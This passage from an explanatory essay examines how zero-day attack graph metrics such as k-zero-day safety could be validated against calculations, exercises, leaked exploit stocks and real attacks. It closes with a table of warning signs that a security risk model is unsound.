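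A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A program can calculate k correctly even if k has nothing to do with real break-ins. A model that gives every network a tenth of its true risk ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated, while one that gives every network the average risk is calibrated but can't rank them.

### Testing the calculation

Most published experiments on zero-day attack graphs test only the calculation. Albanese and colleagues measured how fast their algorithms ran and how close their estimates came to the true k, and neither result depends on whether attackers ever use zero-days.

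Zhang and colleagues' simulations go a little further because they compare the diversity scores with the results of simulated attacks, on networks grown from a few small graphs of real networks. But the simulations assigned attackers their abilities at random, whereas a state attacker can examine the network and then research the products it finds there.

An analyst can run three quick checks of the calculation on any model. If h is zero for every product, the result should match that of an ordinary attack graph of published flaws. If every probability in the model is one, the attacker should be certain to reach the asset whenever a route exists. Raising a single h should never lower the risk. These checks catch programming errors, but a model can pass all of them even if its routes and inputs are wrong.

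### Do the rankings match real attacks?

Wang and colleagues left a field evaluation of k to future work because they lacked the data. A proper test needs records of attacks and details of the networks, including each machine's configuration, the firewall rules and the access policies. The sample also has to be representative of both attacks and networks. They suggest building k into an existing analysis tool to see how well it works in practice, which would show whether administrators find it useful. Testing whether k predicts break-ins would require recording it before any attack and keeping records for the networks that stayed safe as well.

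The closest published comparison used known flaws. In *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) combined the CVSS ratings of each system's flaws into one score in several ways, then compared the scores with the time attackers needed to break in during an international cyber defence exercise. Wang and colleagues cite the work as showing a correlation, but the scores alone didn't predict the time accurately. Scores that used all of a system's flaws did better than those that used only the worst one.

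That is some reason for caution about k, which is also based only on the attacker's easiest option. The evidence is indirect because only public flaws have CVSS ratings, and participants in an exercise can't spend two years looking for a missing exploit.

*An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) examines the accuracy of the graphs themselves. Such a tool takes a scanner's list of flaws and predicts which privileges an attacker could gain by exploiting several in sequence. Comparing those predictions with what attackers manage to do is the right way to test it. But the scanner lists only published flaws, so even perfectly accurate predictions would leave the placeholder exploits for unknown flaws untested.

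Other developers have tested their tools against substitutes for real attacks. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of CySeMoL, which estimates the probability of a successful attack on an organisation's systems, compared its results with case studies and the judgement of security professionals. The tool Malcoda builds a Bayesian network from the data that security products collect. In a virtual company network, its probabilities tracked the alerts from an intrusion detection system.

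Both substitutes are weak for zero-days. If experts underestimate a state's stock of exploits, a model that matches their estimates will be wrong too. And if a zero-day attack sets off no alert, a model that gave it a low probability will appear correct.

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed attempts to measure security between 1981 and 2008. It concluded that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear", and that it was also unclear what valid results existed for systems in everyday operation. A reply on Shostack + Friends Blog, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, objected that Verendel's target, the idea that numbers can correctly represent security, was too broad. The reply argued that nobody can correctly represent "health" with a number either, but doctors measure many useful things about it. It added that something can be useful without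 being correct.

This is a reasonable defence of using k to choose between two firewall settings. But showing that k is useful also takes evidence, such as organisations that acted on the metric having fewer break-ins than similar ones that didn't. None of the tests described here made that comparison.

### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Calibration is harder to test because break-ins are rare and defenders miss some of them. Suppose a model gives each of 30 similar networks a 1% chance of a break-in this year, when the true chance is 10%. If defenders notice every break-in, the probability of a year with none is only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the data would probably reveal the error. But if they notice only one break-in in ten, the probability of a year with no detected break-ins is 74%, the same as if the model were right and defenders noticed every break-in. More data of this kind can't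 distinguish the two cases unless the detection rate is known.

The instance success probability is easier to check, since testers can try an exploit on many machines and count how often it works. In *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues asked security experts at a cyber defence exercise how an attacker's chance of running code on a remote machine is affected by a memory protection, the attacker's access, and whether exploits existed for flaws of high or medium severity. Researchers can use an exercise to compare such estimates with outcomes. An exercise doesn't help with h, because the organisers decide which exploits the attackers can use or leave them to find published ones.

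Testing h requires knowing which exploits an attacker holds, and a leaked collection is probably the best opportunity to find out. Before opening it, analysts could write down their estimate of h for each of 40 products. If those estimates average 0.2, they should expect to find exploits for about eight products. Finding exploits for 25 would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low for that attacker. The leak would still cover only one attacker at one time, and it might be incomplete.

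Some researchers prefer to avoid exact probabilities. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) cites a warning from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that precise probabilities can make estimates look objective. It proposes asking several experts and using the full spread of their answers, which it claims avoids the usual problems of calibration. The spread shows more of the uncertainty than a single number does, but it measures how much the experts disagree, and experts who agree closely can all be wrong.

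### The argument for k, premise by premise

Without field data, the case for k-zero-day safety depends on an argument. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker has few working zero-days at any one time, because each lasts only until someone discloses the flaw and fixes it.
2. Having one of them makes the attacker little more likely to have another.
3. The graph contains every route to the asset.
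4. Therefore, a network with a higher k is at lower risk.

The assumption that zero-days are scarce may not hold for a state attacker, who may have a large stock and can look for any others needed. Wang and colleagues use Stuxnet to show that administrators should prepare for several zero-days at once, but Stuxnet is also evidence against scarcity, since its makers had four at the same time.

Their best reply is to suggest requiring a higher k when more zero-days are available. We can work out how much higher for a single route if h is the same for every product, the exploits always work, and holding one exploit doesn't change the chance of holding another. The attacker then succeeds with probability hᵏ, so we need the smallest k that brings this below the chosen limit.

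| h for each product | k needed to keep the risk below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 21 |

The reply works for the first two rows. In the last row, the operator would need 21 different products in series, which nobody is going to build. This is another instance of the 1/h result. One product that the attacker probably can't exploit would help more, but finding one requires an estimate of h for each product, not just a count.

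Exploits for different products may not be independent, since one research team may be good at attacking many products, and one theft may supply exploits for all of them. Wang and colleagues can answer that their metric doesn't depend on any statistical model. This is a reasonable defense for a ranking, because an attacker can't be more likely to hold exploits for both A and B than for A alone, so adding a requirement never makes the attack easier.

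The improvement can be very small, though. Suppose h is 0.3 for each product, and an attacker who has an exploit for A also has one for B 90% of the time. Requiring both exploits cuts the risk from 0.30 to 0.27. If the exploits were independent, it would cut the risk to 0.09. In both cases k rises from 1 to 2.

Attack graphs often omit suppliers, insiders and client software, which a state attacker is better placed than most to exploit. A defender of k could reply that the totals may be too low, but that comparing two versions of a network is still fair because both usually have the same omissions.

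That holds only if the change doesn't affect the missing routes. In the worked estimate, design B adds a third product, Y, which may bring in another supplier with its own updates and support connection. Suppose the weaker attacker has an independent 1% chance of reaching the weights through that supplier. The attacker's total chance of success against design B then rises from 0.07% to about 1.07%, which is worse than the 0.90% for design A. Against the stronger attacker, B is still better unless the supplier route succeeds more than about 23% of the time, which is high but not absurd for a top-priority state operation.

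The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. It also requires the networks to have similar numbers of routes and products that are similarly hard to exploit. Two networks with the same k differed nineteenfold in risk when only the number of routes changed. The argument is most defensible when k is used only for changes that remove routes or add requirements to them without opening new ones. Even then, a higher k alone supports only the claim that the network is no easier for a state attacker to break into than before.

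### Models that try to do without h

Because h is hard to check, researchers have looked for models that don't need it. They have tried games with secret exploits, simulations in which the defender sees only part of the graph, and machine learning.

In a game-theoretic model, the attacker and defender each choose their actions in response to the other. These models normally assume that each side knows every action available to the other, which rules out zero-days. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) instead gives the attacker one secret exploit. Both sides know which exploits are possible and how likely each one is, but only the attacker knows which one it has. The defender learns which exploit it is as soon as the attacker uses it.

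The test used a simulated network of ten devices, loosely modelled on the Volt Typhoon campaign. The simulation produced a strategy for each side by repeatedly improving its response to the other. Against the resulting attack strategy, the matching defence scored about −32 on average, where higher is better. Random defence scored −73 and no defence −108. A fixed schedule of scans and resets scored −1,500, probably because the resets kept interrupting useful work.

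The scores depend heavily on the set-up. Since 40% of the devices were already compromised at the start, an attacker who did nothing against the best defence still scored 240, compared with 612 for the best attack. A longer list of possible zero-day exploits helped the defender if the network had a fixed number of flaws, but helped the attacker if the number of flaws grew with the list. With a fixed number of flaws, the longer list made the attacker's one exploit less likely to fit any given device.

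The game still depends on a prior. Lanier and Vorobeychik say that assuming a known distribution is not a strong requirement, because the distribution can make every possible exploit equally likely. But if exactly one exploit on the list works against the gateway, h for the gateway is 0.1 with ten exploits on the list and 0.01 with 100, so choosing the length of the list also chooses h.

The simulation in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, where hiding part of the graph made the defender do worse, uses a game called Cut-The-Rope. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) gives the rules. The defender inspects one point in the attack graph per round, while the attacker moves unseen at its own pace. If the defender inspects a point on the attacker's path before the attacker reaches the target, the attacker must start again.

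A modeller who hides points from the defender doesn't have to decide which exploits the attacker holds, but must still decide which points to hide. Hiding them at random overstates how well the defender would do. If a random 25% of the points are hidden, an attacker whose route has four points has only about a 0.4% chance (0.25⁴) of avoiding inspection completely. But if the defender has forgotten the whole management network, an attacker there may never pass a point that anyone checks. A better experiment would hide one such group of points at a time and measure which omission weakens the defence most.

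Basta, Ben Hmida and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-ZD*, use machine learning to find connections that would help an attacker reach critical machines. Their program then changes the firewall rules to block those connections. They don't try to predict flaws, reasoning that an attacker who can't connect to a machine can't exploit its flaws over the network, known or unknown.

The program's accuracy ranged from 92% to 100% on four networks, two real ones from a law firm and a university and two artificial ones. When it was trained on one network and used on another, its accuracy ranged from 88% to 99%. A breakdown for the smaller real network shows 46 errors in 383 connections, which is an accuracy of 88%, but the paper reports 92% for that network elsewhere.

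"Accuracy" here means agreement with labels based on what the organisations' administrators considered risky. The data from the four networks contains no zero-day attacks. The results therefore show that the program can copy administrators' judgement, which could save them a lot of work, but not that attackers would use the connections it flags. If the administrators overlook a type of route, the program will probably learn to overlook it too.

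### Signs that a model is unsound

A model with crude assumptions can still be useful if its paper states them. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026), for example, assumes that exploiting any flaw in a program leaves the attacker in the same position. A reader can see that this would be wrong for a flaw that only leaks memory, and allow for it. The paper's graph also contains a loop between a database server and an engineering workstation, which an ordinary Bayesian network couldn't represent. Unstated assumptions are a greater concern for reviewers, though many of them leave visible signs.

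| Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| The model gives zero risk because a scan found no published flaws. | Does the graph contain placeholder exploits? |
| The inputs don't name an attacker, a date or a product version. | What event does each h describe? |
| The analyst calculated h from a severity score. | How often would the attacker have to gain an exploit, and how long would each have to last, to give that h? |
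| The risk approaches 100% as the operator adds identical servers. | Do the servers share a capability node? |
| The risk rises when the analyst splits one product into several parts. | Do the parts together still have the product's original h? |
| On the three-host network, k is the same under both policies. | Does the program count a free privilege escalation as another flaw? |
| Closing a connection raises the risk, or raising an h lowers it. | Is there a programming error? |
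| The real network has loops but the graph has none. | Did the analyst delete a route that an attacker could use? |
| The report gives one figure for all attackers. | Did the analyst average h before multiplying? |
| One extra route or shared library changes the result severalfold. | Has someone outside the team reviewed the list of components? |
| The result has three significant figures and no range. | What happens when h is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8? |
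| The developers call the model "validated" without describing the test. | Did they test the running time, simulated attackers, agreement with experts, or real attacks? |
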